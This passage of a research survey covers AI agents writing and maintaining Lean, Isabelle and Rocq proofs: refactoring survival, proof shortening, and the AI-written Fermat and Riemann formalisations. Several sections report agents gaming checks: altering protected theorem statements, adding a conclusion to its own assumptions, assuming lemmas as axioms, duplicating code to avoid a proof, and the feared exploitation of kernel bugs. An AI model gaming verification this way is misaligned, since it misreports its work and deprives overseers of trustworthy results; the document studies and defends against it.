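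A smaller project in Lean had a similar outcome. In *Agentic Proof Automation*, Xu and Odersky (2026) added mutable references to a formal model of a programming language. An agent fixed ten problems in one broken file in 14 minutes. It also found that one theorem was now false, because the new rules let a program read memory it had no permission to use. The agent marked the affected cases with `sorry` and reported the problem, and a person told it to correct the rules. Across the project, agents succeeded at 87% of 189 tasks, and 16% of the tasks needed human intervention.

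Using models from 2025, Xu and Odersky found their agents poor at coming up with original ideas and too ready to agree with people's proposals. Codex's proposal for the garbage collector in April 2026 was better than those findings would suggest, though Wang does not claim that Codex worked out the whole approach by itself.

### How often agents change what they were asked to prove

Paraskevopoulou's weakened theorem was one incident. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, measured how often something similar happens. They gave a GPT-5.6 model 12 broken Isabelle proofs and marked the text it was allowed to edit. A separate program then compared the files before and after each repair. A repair counted only if it passed both tests:

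$$\text{accepted} \iff \text{Isabelle accepts the files} \;\wedge\; \text{only permitted text changed}$$

Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 of 180 runs, but in six of those the model had changed protected text. In one case it had added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions, which makes any theorem easy to prove. In the other five it had deleted text around the proof. All six happened when the model could edit the whole file and try several times, and they made up 9% of the accepted results under those conditions. The six came from only two of the 12 proofs, and all 12 were from the researchers' own projects, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

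When the model could return only the body of the proof, it could not change the statement. It made 29 valid repairs in 36 runs this way, compared with 31 when it could see and edit the whole file. In both cases it started with Isabelle's error message. Preventing changes to the statement is worth two fewer repairs, at least for repairs that need no changes elsewhere.

Changes can also build up over a long project. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, used ChatGPT to help prove that a controller for two connected water tanks meets four requirements, such as never letting a tank overflow. Isabelle accepted the resulting 16 files, which had no unproved steps and no added axioms. But the researchers found that 16 of the 100 definitions and statements in their original outline had changed in substance. Some changes were necessary,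 such as filling in definitions that the outline had left open. However, the final theorem assumed three of the four requirements it was supposed to prove.

### Rules for agents that edit proofs

The simplest rule is to settle the theorem statements before the agent starts, so that statement matching can detect any change. Paraskevopoulou let the agent write the statements, so there was no trusted version to compare them with. If the fuel condition had been settled in advance, the agent would have got stuck on it, and the person in charge would have learned that the theorem was false.

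A complete freeze would have made the garbage collector repair impossible, since its specification had to change. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version of Wang's approach, in which agents verified parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library written in C. A proving agent can add helper lemmas but cannot change a definition, a theorem statement or a function's specification. If it decides that a goal can't be proved as stated, it must stop and report the exact change it proposes, why the change is unavoidable and why it is true of the C code.

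In one such case, a loop invariant allowed a combination of states that the C program could never reach. The agent explained why and proposed a stronger invariant, and a person checked the argument and approved it. Agents then proved the stronger condition at each of the nine places where the code has to establish it. Wang and colleagues had a similar rule for their port of CompCert to Lean. A counterexample that Lean had checked could justify reopening a statement that had already passed review.

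*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes using an agent to write and verify a small solver for logical formulas in Rocq. The agent was good at updating the proofs after a change, but it also altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms. It once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a refactoring was correct. Spiwack warns that a reviewer can easily miss one altered statement among hundreds of lines of changed proof, and recommends keeping the important statements separate from the long proofs so that any change to them stands out.

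Searching for unproved steps takes less work and needs little judgement. Shlyakhtun and colleagues ran Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command on every main theorem to list the axioms and unfinished lemmas it depends on. They found only standard axioms and some deliberate assumptions about memory allocation. *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* recommends a setting that makes the F* verifier reject any proof containing an assumed step.

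These searches don't examine the conditions in a theorem's statement, so they would have missed both the weakened fuel theorem and the old invariant in the garbage collector. A review limited to changed definitions would also have missed the old invariant, because the program had changed but the invariant's definition had not. Wang's audit found it by tracing the theorem's assumptions back to the C specification.

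Keeping a statement fixed also preserves any mistake in it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM whose specification always used two bits per number. That is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme, but the code matched the specification and every proof passed. The error appeared only when the developers ran standard test cases for the larger versions. Shlyakhtun and colleagues tested before the proofs, comparing recordings of real runs of the C decoder with their formal model. This led to six corrections before the agents began the proofs that depended on them.

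## How well AI-written proofs survive refactoring

Mandiga and Li compared AI-written and human-written proofs about small Lean programs and found that the AI-written ones more often still passed after the programs were refactored. When AI-written proofs failed, though, a simple edit was less likely to fix them than it was to fix failed human-written proofs. The AI system's 29-step proof for seL4 looked more brittle than the human one, but it is a single example.

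### The RefactorProof experiment

The RefactorProof benchmark builds on *VERINA* (2025), a collection of 189 Lean programming tasks. Each task has a program and a specification, and for 46 of them *VERINA* also includes a proof written by hand. All but four tasks compiled in the version of Lean used for RefactorProof.

A script rewrote the remaining 185 programs in up to five ways. It chose each edit from the program text, without using the specification or the proof. Lean proved 458 of the rewritten programs equivalent to their originals, and the researchers checked the original proof, unchanged, against each of them. They kept the equivalence proofs in separate files so that the original proofs couldn't use them.

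The survival rate for one program, $\mathrm{PSR}_i$, is the share of its refactored versions on which the unchanged proof passes, as in the first section. The benchmark averages this rate over the $N$ tasks with a valid proof:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{PSR}_i$$

A task with many versions counts no more than a task with few.

### Five kinds of refactoring

All five edits apply to this small function, which computes a delivery fee from a weight:

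```lean
-- Original
def fee (n : Nat) : Nat := if n < 10 then 5 else n + 2

-- Let introduction: name the result, then return it
def fee (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  let tmp : Nat := if n < 10 then 5 else n + 2
  tmp

-- Helper extraction: move the whole body into a new function
private def feeBody (n : Nat) : Nat := if n < 10 then 5 else n + 2
def fee (n : Nat) : Nat := feeBody n

-- Branch extraction: move only the "else" branch
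private def feeElse (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 2
def fee (n : Nat) : Nat := if n < 10 then 5 else feeElse n

-- Operand swap
def fee (n : Nat) : Nat := if n < 10 then 5 else 2 + n

-- Conditional inversion: negate the test and exchange the branches
def fee (n : Nat) : Nat := if ¬ (n < 10) then n + 2 else 5
```

Lean can confirm that a let introduction or an extraction is harmless by unfolding definitions alone. For an inversion and nearly every swap, it needs a theorem, such as $n + 2 = 2 + n$. Mandiga and Li classify the two extractions as structural changes and the swap and inversion as semantic changes.

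Most programs allow a let introduction (180 versions) and a helper extraction (178). The other edits need a particular kind of expression, so there are only 50 swaps, 32 inversions and 18 branch extractions. Every proof in the main comparison survived let introduction, so a proof that survives nothing else still scores about 50% on a typical task. As a result, the overall rates are higher than they would be on harder changes.

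### The lastDigit example

In one VERINA task, `lastDigit`, a function returns the last decimal digit of a number. The human proof fails after helper extraction, but the proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, still passes. The code below shows the two strategies on a simplified theorem, which states only that the digit is less than 10.

```lean
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

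-- The human proof's strategy
theorem below_ten (n : Nat) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  unfold lastDigit
  simp [Nat.mod_lt]

-- The model's strategy
theorem below_ten' (n : Nat) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  have h : lastDigit n = n % 10 := rfl
  rw [h]
  simp [Nat.mod_lt]
```

The library lemma `Nat.mod_lt` states that a remainder is smaller than the divisor. Suppose a programmer moves `n % 10` into a helper called `lastDigitBody`. In the first proof, `unfold` now turns the goal into `lastDigitBody n < 10`. This goal contains no remainder, so the lemma doesn't apply and Lean stops with the error "simp made no progress". The real human proof fails with the same error.

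The second proof begins by stating what the function returns. Lean checks this equation with `rfl`, which unfolds both sides as far as necessary, so it unfolds the helper too and still reaches `n % 10`. The next line puts `n % 10` into the goal, and the last line works unchanged.

This strategy can also break. If a proof uses `rfl` to prove that `fee n` equals the original expression, and a programmer then changes `n + 2` to `2 + n`, the `rfl` line fails because unfolding alone can't show that the two sums are equal.

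### Survival rates

Mandiga and Li tested three specialised provers, which are language models trained to write formal proofs. Each had five attempts at every task, using only the original program, and the researchers kept the first proof that Lean accepted. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of proofs | Tasks with a proof | All refactorings | Structural | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
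| Human | 46 | 47.9% (44.0–52.0) | 4.3% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 31 | 59.3% (52.4–66.4) | 13.3% | 72.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 29 | 64.6% (57.8–72.1) | 26.8% | 72.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 26 | 64.5% (56.5–72.8) | 26.0% | 67.6% |

These rows cover different tasks, so the fairer comparison uses only tasks for which both the prover and a human wrote a proof.

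| Prover | Shared tasks | Human | Prover | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 25 | 43.6% | 59.2% | 15.6 (8.0–24.3) |
| Goedel, 8 billion | 23 | 43.0% | 63.4% | 20.3 (12.0–29.0) |
| Goedel, 32 billion | 21 | 43.5% | 62.4% | 18.8 (10.1–28.1) |

The provers' proofs had a higher overall rate than the human proof on about half the shared tasks and tied on the rest. Without let introduction, the provers' lead grows to 24 to 33 points. For structural changes alone, the lead is 14 to 24 points, but the intervals around these figures are wide, and DeepSeek's sometimes reaches zero when the researchers repeat the calculation with a different random seed.

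Whether a proof survives refactoring seems to depend more on its strategy than on who wrote it. All but one of the 46 human proofs begin by unfolding the function, which makes the next command depend on the exact text of the function's body. In the seL4 example, it was the AI system that unfolded definitions.

No strategy did well on every change. After an extraction, prover-written proofs that used the `rfl` strategy survived at least once in all six tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other prover-written proofs. After a swap or inversion, the `rfl` proofs did not survive in any of three tasks. Proofs that passed the function's name to `simp` survived in 17 of 19 tasks, because `simp` rewrites many equivalent expressions to the same form. These groups are small, and the researchers defined them after seeing the results.

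Mandiga and Li also tried making the provers start with `unfold`. This lowered Goedel's survival rate by 17 points on structural changes and raised it by 24 on semantic ones. The effects were reversed for DeepSeek, so a single opening command doesn't explain the gap.

### Why a proof that breaks more often can be easier to repair

After an extraction, the obvious repair is to add the new helper's name to a command that already unfolds or simplifies the function. In the `lastDigit` example, `unfold lastDigit` becomes `unfold lastDigit lastDigitBody`. Mandiga and Li applied this kind of edit to every failed proof that contained a suitable command. It repaired 51 of 54 human proofs (94%) and 58 of 85 prover-written ones (68%).

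The lower repair rate for the provers' proofs does not appear to be mainly a result of their easiest cases never needing repair. Human proofs survived 3 of 57 structural changes, and adding one name repaired them in another 51, so at most one added name was enough in 54 cases (95%). The provers' proofs survived 22 of 110 changes, and adding one name repaired them in another 58, for a total of 80 cases (73%). The two groups cover partly different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

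A proof survives a change if it still checks without edits. A broken proof is easier to repair when fewer commands rely on the changed detail and a maintainer can easily find them. A typical human proof here has 12 tactics and unfolds the function once, at the start. Almost any extraction breaks it, but the fix restores exactly the goal that the remaining commands were written for. The provers' proofs typically have 23 to 33 tactics, and several may depend on the function's definition, so adding a name to one may leave the others broken. Adding a name worked for 53 of 57 `unfold` commands, but only 16 of 37 `simp` commands.

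For this kind of refactoring, the human proofs' low survival rate matters little in practice, because the programmer knows the helper's name and a script could add it to the proof automatically. A proof that breaks less often but needs an hour of investigation each time it does could easily take more work to maintain. Mandiga and Li didn't measure repair time or try to repair the proofs that the simple edit couldn't fix.

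### How far the result extends

The shared tasks are among the simplest in the collection. None of their programs is recursive, and the typical program and specification are one line each. Across all 185 tasks, 42% of programs are recursive and the typical program is six lines long. Operand swaps also skew towards easy cases. Lean's automatic check confirmed only 50 of 122 swaps, because swaps in recursive programs often need a proof by induction, which the check doesn't attempt.

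The human proofs in VERINA were written to check the benchmark's quality, so there was no reason to make them last. seL4's engineers, by contrast, deliberately keep proof scripts from depending on details that may change. The results are therefore no evidence that AI-written proofs last longer than those of experienced proof engineers.

The provers are small open models, and each solved less than a sixth of the 189 tasks. Later systems do much better. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, which resolved all 189 tasks. *Eureka* (2026) lists four agent systems that each prove at least 84.7%, one of them using an open-weight model. These agents revise their proofs using Lean's feedback, which may give the proofs a different style. Researchers could now repeat the experiment on the longer and recursive programs that the small provers failed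 on.

Survival also varied between proofs by the same model. For the larger Goedel model, 71% of tasks with several valid proofs had at least one refactoring that broke some of those proofs but not others. If Mandiga and Li had picked each prover's least robust valid proof, that model's lead on structural changes would have been small or absent. A project could use this variation by generating several proofs, testing them on automatically refactored programs and keeping the one that survives most often.

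Finally, the specifications and the versions of Lean and Mathlib all stayed the same. None of the five edits introduces a new algorithm, changes a data structure or even reorders a function's arguments. The changes to seL4 and the garbage collector that took the most work required new invariants, and a survival rate on these five edits can't predict how well AI-written proofs would survive changes like those.

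### Training models to shorten proofs

People often complain that AI-written proofs are too long, and shorter proofs might seem easier to maintain. One AI proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal version. Training usually rewards any proof that Lean accepts, so it does little to encourage short proofs.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to shorten such proofs. They had no human examples of long proofs and their shorter versions, so they used Lean to create them. The model proposed four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The researchers then trained the model on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter, and repeated the process. In another form of training, the model received a reward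 equal to the fraction it removed from a proof of length $|x|$ to leave a valid proof of length $|y|$:

$$R = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|}$$

An invalid or longer proof earned nothing. Length here means the number of tokens, leaving out comments and line breaks.

To shorten a new proof, the system first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then writes many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from that one. After eight rounds, proofs of school-level competition problems in the miniF2F collection were 87% shorter on average. Proofs of university-level problems in PutnamBench were 57% shorter, and four long Olympiad proofs were 49% shorter. Longer proofs were generally harder to shorten.

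Gu and colleagues measured length and checking time, but not whether the shorter proofs survive changes. Two thirds of the PutnamBench proofs ran at least 10% faster after shortening. Some ran much slower, usually because the model had replaced a careful argument with a brute-force search. *Lean Refactor* gives an example about four natural numbers whose conditions include $ab + a + b = 524$. A short proof tries every value of $b$ up to 525, while a proof of more than 130 lines uses the factorisation $(a+1)(b+1) = 525$ and compiles over 20 times faster.

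Simplifying proofs has only a small effect on the build time of a whole library. Ilin reports five rounds of simplification in Lean Pool, which removed between 511 and 54,965 lines each. Four rounds made the build 1% to 6% faster, and one made it 5% slower.

### Whether shorter proofs last longer

RefactorProof found no detectable effect of proof length. Even among proofs of similar length (10 to 30 lines), AI-written proofs survived 43% of structural and semantic changes, while human-written proofs survived 11%.

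*Lean Refactor* provides the most direct test of how shortening AI-written proofs affects whether they survive Lean upgrades. It takes original and shortened proofs for Lean 4.19 and recompiles both unchanged on later releases up to 4.29. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote the originals, although an appendix describes them as human-written. The table shows how many of each still passed on 4.29.

| Collection | Original | Shortened by ProofOptimizer | Shortened by Lean Refactor |
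|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 194 proofs | 140 (72%) | 161 (83%) | 166 (86%) |
| PutnamBench, 75 proofs | 52 (69%) | 42 (56%) | 43 (57%) |

Proofs shortened by Lean Refactor survived upgrades better than the originals on the easier problems, in miniF2F, but worse on the harder ones, in PutnamBench. Nearly all of the difference appeared in the upgrade from Lean 4.22 to 4.23, when miniF2F lost 36 originals and 14 shortened proofs, while PutnamBench lost 3 originals and 13 shortened proofs. Before that upgrade, the numbers of surviving original and shortened proofs differed by at most two in each collection. Different changes to Lean and Mathlib might have reversed either result.

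Counting the outside lemmas a proof cites is a poor way to predict whether it will survive a library upgrade. One argument for short proofs is that they often cite fewer outside lemmas, so name changes in the library are less likely to break them. Lean Refactor reduced the number of outside lemmas in 64% of PutnamBench proofs and 51% of miniF2F proofs, but its PutnamBench proofs survived upgrades less well than the originals. A proof that cites few lemmas may still break when the behavior of `simp` changes.

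Entries to the Lean Refactor Arena, a public contest, score points for reducing a proof's length, reducing the work Lean has to do, and compiling unchanged on several listed versions. According to the contest's *Contributing*, keeping the theorem identical in every version helps distinguish a robust short proof from one tuned to a single version. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) describes an entry that cut length by 77% and Lean's work by 82% on average over 60 proofs, all of which compiled on every listed version.

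Short proofs can therefore work across versions if somebody selects for both. But the system could test each candidate on the listed versions before accepting it, so its score doesn't predict whether the proofs will work in the next release. Some of the methods may also make proofs more brittle. One step in Cheng's pipeline makes proofs refer to assumptions by names that Lean generates. Ringer and colleagues warn against the same practice in Rocq, where a small change to a theorem or proof can change the generated names and break the commands that use them. The contest never changes the theorem, so its scores may not reflect this problem.

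Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proof-Refactor* that shortening proofs is the wrong goal. Their agents look for useful steps inside a long proof, turn them into general lemmas and rewrite the proof to call those lemmas. On 96 AI-written PutnamBench proofs, an AI judge gave the results an average score of 4.19 for qualities such as structure and readability, compared with 3.75 for an ordinary coding agent. The judge and human reviewers agreed on which version was better in 75% of the cases the reviewers checked. The approach is promising because clear lemmas help seL4's maintainers limit the damage from a change, but the scores don't measure how well the rewritten proofs survive later changes.

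### Whether more automated proofs last longer

The idea that automation makes proofs last is old. *Set Theory for Verification*, an early paper on Isabelle, argues that automatic tools generally adapt to changes, whereas a proof that spells out every step breaks after the slightest change. It describes a 28-command proof of a pigeonhole principle that still worked after a definition changed, although its author attributed this partly to luck.

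RefactorProof supports this only for some changes. Of the provers' proofs that passed the function's name to `simp`, 56 of 67 survived a swap or inversion. After an extraction, only 10 of 92 proofs based on `simp` or its relative `dsimp` survived, because these tactics don't normally unfold a new helper unless the script names it.

Automation can also introduce instability, as the Mariposa study showed for automatic solvers. *Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction* (2024) notes that researchers have often recommended heavy automation to stabilise proofs in proof assistants, but have done much less to stabilise proofs that are already highly automated.

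When a programmer extracts a helper function, they can sometimes prevent the failure without editing the proof. Marking the new helper `@[simp]` makes `simp` unfold it automatically, which would be enough for the first proof in the simplified `lastDigit` example to pass again.

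## The Fermat and Riemann proofs, at 13 and 17 million lines

Most of the proofs in the refactoring experiment had no more than a few dozen lines. In 2026 AI systems also wrote three Lean proofs of more than a million lines, two of them several times longer than Mathlib. Reading the longest at one line per second, without stopping, would take nearly seven months. Anyone who trusts such a proof is relying on automatic checks and a theorem statement short enough for a person to read.

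### The unit-distance proof of June 2026

The shortest of the three is about Paul Erdős's problem of how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 ChatGPT produced a counterexample to the answer Erdős had conjectured. Kevin Buzzard (2026) describes its formalisation in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. The company Logical Intelligence soon formalised the argument, but its version assumed a deep theorem of number theory that takes more than 100 pages to prove. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version with no unproved assumptions. He had steered OpenAI's Sol model, which wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, including proofs of hard theorems of global class field theory. A year earlier, formalising that subject had seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard.

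Buzzard found the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent". In July he checked another AI-written counterexample, this one to a question by Alexander Grothendieck and only 1,076 lines long. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that it compiled and that its statement used only concepts from Mathlib. Much of the difference in length probably comes from background theory, since the unit-distance proof required formalizing class field theory first.

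### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Buzzard leads a project, funded from 2024 to 2029, to formalise a proof in Lean. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents finished a different formalisation in eleven days.

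Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof of about 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas local to individual proof files. The agents produced about six billion tokens. People occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier proof of a special case.

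### How Prove2Me divided the work

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, still came from these attempts.

The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents can't simply share one set of files and fill in each `sorry`, because each edit to a file makes Lean recompile everything that depends on it, and the agents get in one another's way.

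Prove2Me therefore stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs. An agent may also prove a theorem by citing other statements that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. With the `double` function from the first section, it could look like this:

```lean
-- Statement A, not yet proved
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : double n % 2 = 0 := by
  sorry

-- A proof-sketch of statement B, which cites A
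theorem solution (n : Nat) : (double n + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
  have h := double_even n
  omega
```

The second proof contains no `sorry` of its own, so the platform accepts it and records that B depends on A. Another agent can now prove A without downloading or compiling B. When that agent succeeds, the platform marks both as proved. Repeating this step turns one hard theorem into a graph of small tasks, and the agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for an existing result before writing a new one.

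Two rules keep the graph reliable. Nobody can edit a statement or proof-sketch after submitting it, so the lemmas an agent relies on don't change. Each statement also belongs to an isolated environment with a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib. These rules suit a project that has to finish a proof, but they don't keep the proof up to date. To use an old result with a newer Mathlib, somebody presumably has to resubmit its statement and proof in a newer environment.

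Anthropic credits Prove2Me with the success. This is plausible because the platform addresses the problems that stopped the earlier attempts, but Anthropic has not published a test that changed only the platform. Chen and colleagues say their own case studies cannot separate the platform's effect from that of stronger models. In one, six agents using two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines. An earlier project by another group used an older model and needed 30,000 agents and about $100,000 for a development of similar length.

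### Catching false statements

A proof-sketch can cite a false lemma. This can't lead to a false theorem, because nobody can prove the lemma, so the theorem that relies on it stays open. But all the work that depends on the lemma may be wasted. Prove2Me lets an agent submit a disproof of a statement, which is a proof of its negation. While formalising a theorem about hypercubes, one agent cited a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

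In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. At about 10:10 on the morning of the ninth day, a check found a false statement. The agents corrected it and had proved the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma by a general argument, but another worked through a case and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof that used the lemma.

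In another mistake that evening, an agent approved a lemma after cancelling multiplication by a number $r$ from both sides of an equation, much as one concludes $x = y$ from $2x = 2y$. This fails on a 12-hour clock, because doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. Similarly, two different maps in the lemma could become equal after multiplication by $r$. A second agent objected, and the first rechecked its argument and decided to post a correction.

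Checks like these mainly save time, but they matter more for the definitions and the final theorem, where a mistake could pass Lean's checks and change what the proof establishes. On Prove2Me, a person must confirm each of a project's central statements before publication. A separate agent translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, and the person compares the translation with that source.

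### Joining 29,511 proofs into one

Late on 17 August the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One of the agents warned the team not to announce that the formalisation was finished, because Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, using only the statements of the theorems it cited. Separate checks can miss circular reasoning. If the proof of A cites B and the proof of B cites A, Lean accepts both files although they prove neither theorem.

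The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's usual three. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents proved. The team then ran comparator, the statement-matching tool from the first section, and nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel written in Rust. Both accepted the proof.

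### Why Mathlib would not accept the Fermat code

About two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Anthropic published the answer, and the figures in it are Claude's.

Much of the code is duplicated. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Verbatim copies account for about a fifth of all the lines. This happens because Prove2Me isolates proofs in a way that makes it easier for an agent to write a small lemma again than to share it, whereas a Mathlib contributor would state the lemma once.

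Mathlib's maintainers also want theorems in general form, but the agents proved only the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. The files contain results named after Ribet, Wiles and Mazur, and a reader who trusted those names would think they prove more than they do. The project's documentation warns against citing these results as formalisations of the general theorems.

Other obstacles concern how the files are written. The released files have no comments because the agents' comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and the team removed them all. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, which only two of Mathlib's own files exceed. About 11,700 files change the limit on how much computation Lean may use, some to 2,000 times the default, whereas Mathlib has five lines that change it.

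Claude suggested that people could still develop parts of the proof for Mathlib, such as the theory of modular curves, using the AI-written files as a worked example. Buzzard was more positive about building on the code itself. He told Anthropic that the proof shows AI formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon", since its later layers depend on its earlier ones. This dependence is good evidence that the definitions work together within a single version of Lean and Mathlib.

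### Moving the Fermat proof to a newer Lean

The Fermat proof has already been upgraded once, from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 with the matching Mathlib. The upgrade changed 7,620 of the 29,511 main proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those (19% of all main files) needed individual repair. The other 1,948 presumably needed only an edit that a script could apply.

These failures occurred even though the proofs contain a defence against library changes. Almost a third of the code, measured in bytes, is generated preambles that switch off typeclass instances and `simp` lemmas, so that additions to Mathlib don't change how a proof runs. The preambles may well have prevented many failures, but nobody has published a comparison without them. They can't protect a proof from a renamed lemma or a change in Lean itself. Version 4.33.0 changed how far Lean unfolds definitions, so this move may have been harder than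 most.

The result is hard to compare with Lean Pool's failure rates because those count whole projects, and the Fermat proof would count as a single failure.

Anthropic does not report how long the repairs took or how many tokens they used. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory, or about 560 core-hours. To confirm that an upgrade has worked, maintainers need at least one such build, in addition to the smaller ones they run while fixing files.

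### The Riemann proof as published

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

The release has 17.5 million lines in 175,187 files, or about 100 lines per file. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one of the files contains comments. A full build took 21 hours on a powerful machine rented from Amazon. Alpöge released the code without a licence, so others lacked clear permission to modify and redistribute it.

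A volunteer project called rh-trim, which set out to map the code, found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof's lines, or a little over a million. The rest builds the tools that the argument relies on, including much established mathematics that Mathlib doesn't have.

Volunteers couldn't shorten the proof much by deleting whole files. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray mapped the files and found that the main file is the only one that no other file imports. Any unused code must therefore be in files that the proof also needs, or in files that import one another without contributing to the result.

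Mathematicians still had to work out why the proof works. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them, so for now it relies on the Lean code for the missing parts.

### How the community certified the Riemann proof

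A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria, of which only the first needs human judgement: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$:

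$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \ne 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The hypothesis excludes the negative even integers, which are well-known zeros of the zeta function. The condition $s \ne 1$ is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean has to return a value for every input.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions need more care, because Alpöge's release supplied them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. The statements cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Some Dirichlet L-functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, so including 0 in the range would make two of the statements false. Rubinstein also published an explanation of why the formal statements have the intended meaning. The joint certification mentions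 only the Riemann hypothesis itself.

Dozens of people compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) of MIT reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out a hidden change to Mathlib's definitions.

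To check that the statements match, the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, so none of Alpöge's files can affect what the statement means. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that the release proves exactly the same statement. Sutherland's con-leche run confirmed all five main theorems, including those about Dirichlet L-functions.

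Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only Lean's standard three.

Finally, several programs checked the proof itself. The table gives Sutherland's results from the day of the release.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | all 175,187 files | accepted |
| nanoda | the whole exported proof | accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
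| con-leche | the whole exported proof, 1,468,418 declarations | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | all 175,187 files | accepted, five of them only after he raised a limit on computation |

The exported proof is a single data file containing the definitions, statements and proof terms. It is 62 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed. Because it contains no commands for Lean to run, malicious code in the original files can't interfere with the check.

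Independent checkers guard against mistakes in Lean's kernel, because a bug in one program is unlikely to be in all the others. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI systems had become very good at finding kernel bugs, and that some people feared an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to. He created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent.

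The additional checkers are especially useful here because Alpöge's proof uses Lean 4.33.1, which predates the release that removed three ways to prove "False".

### The string-slicing bug

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short, false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked with the usual blue ticks. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick, which the company's researchers found while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

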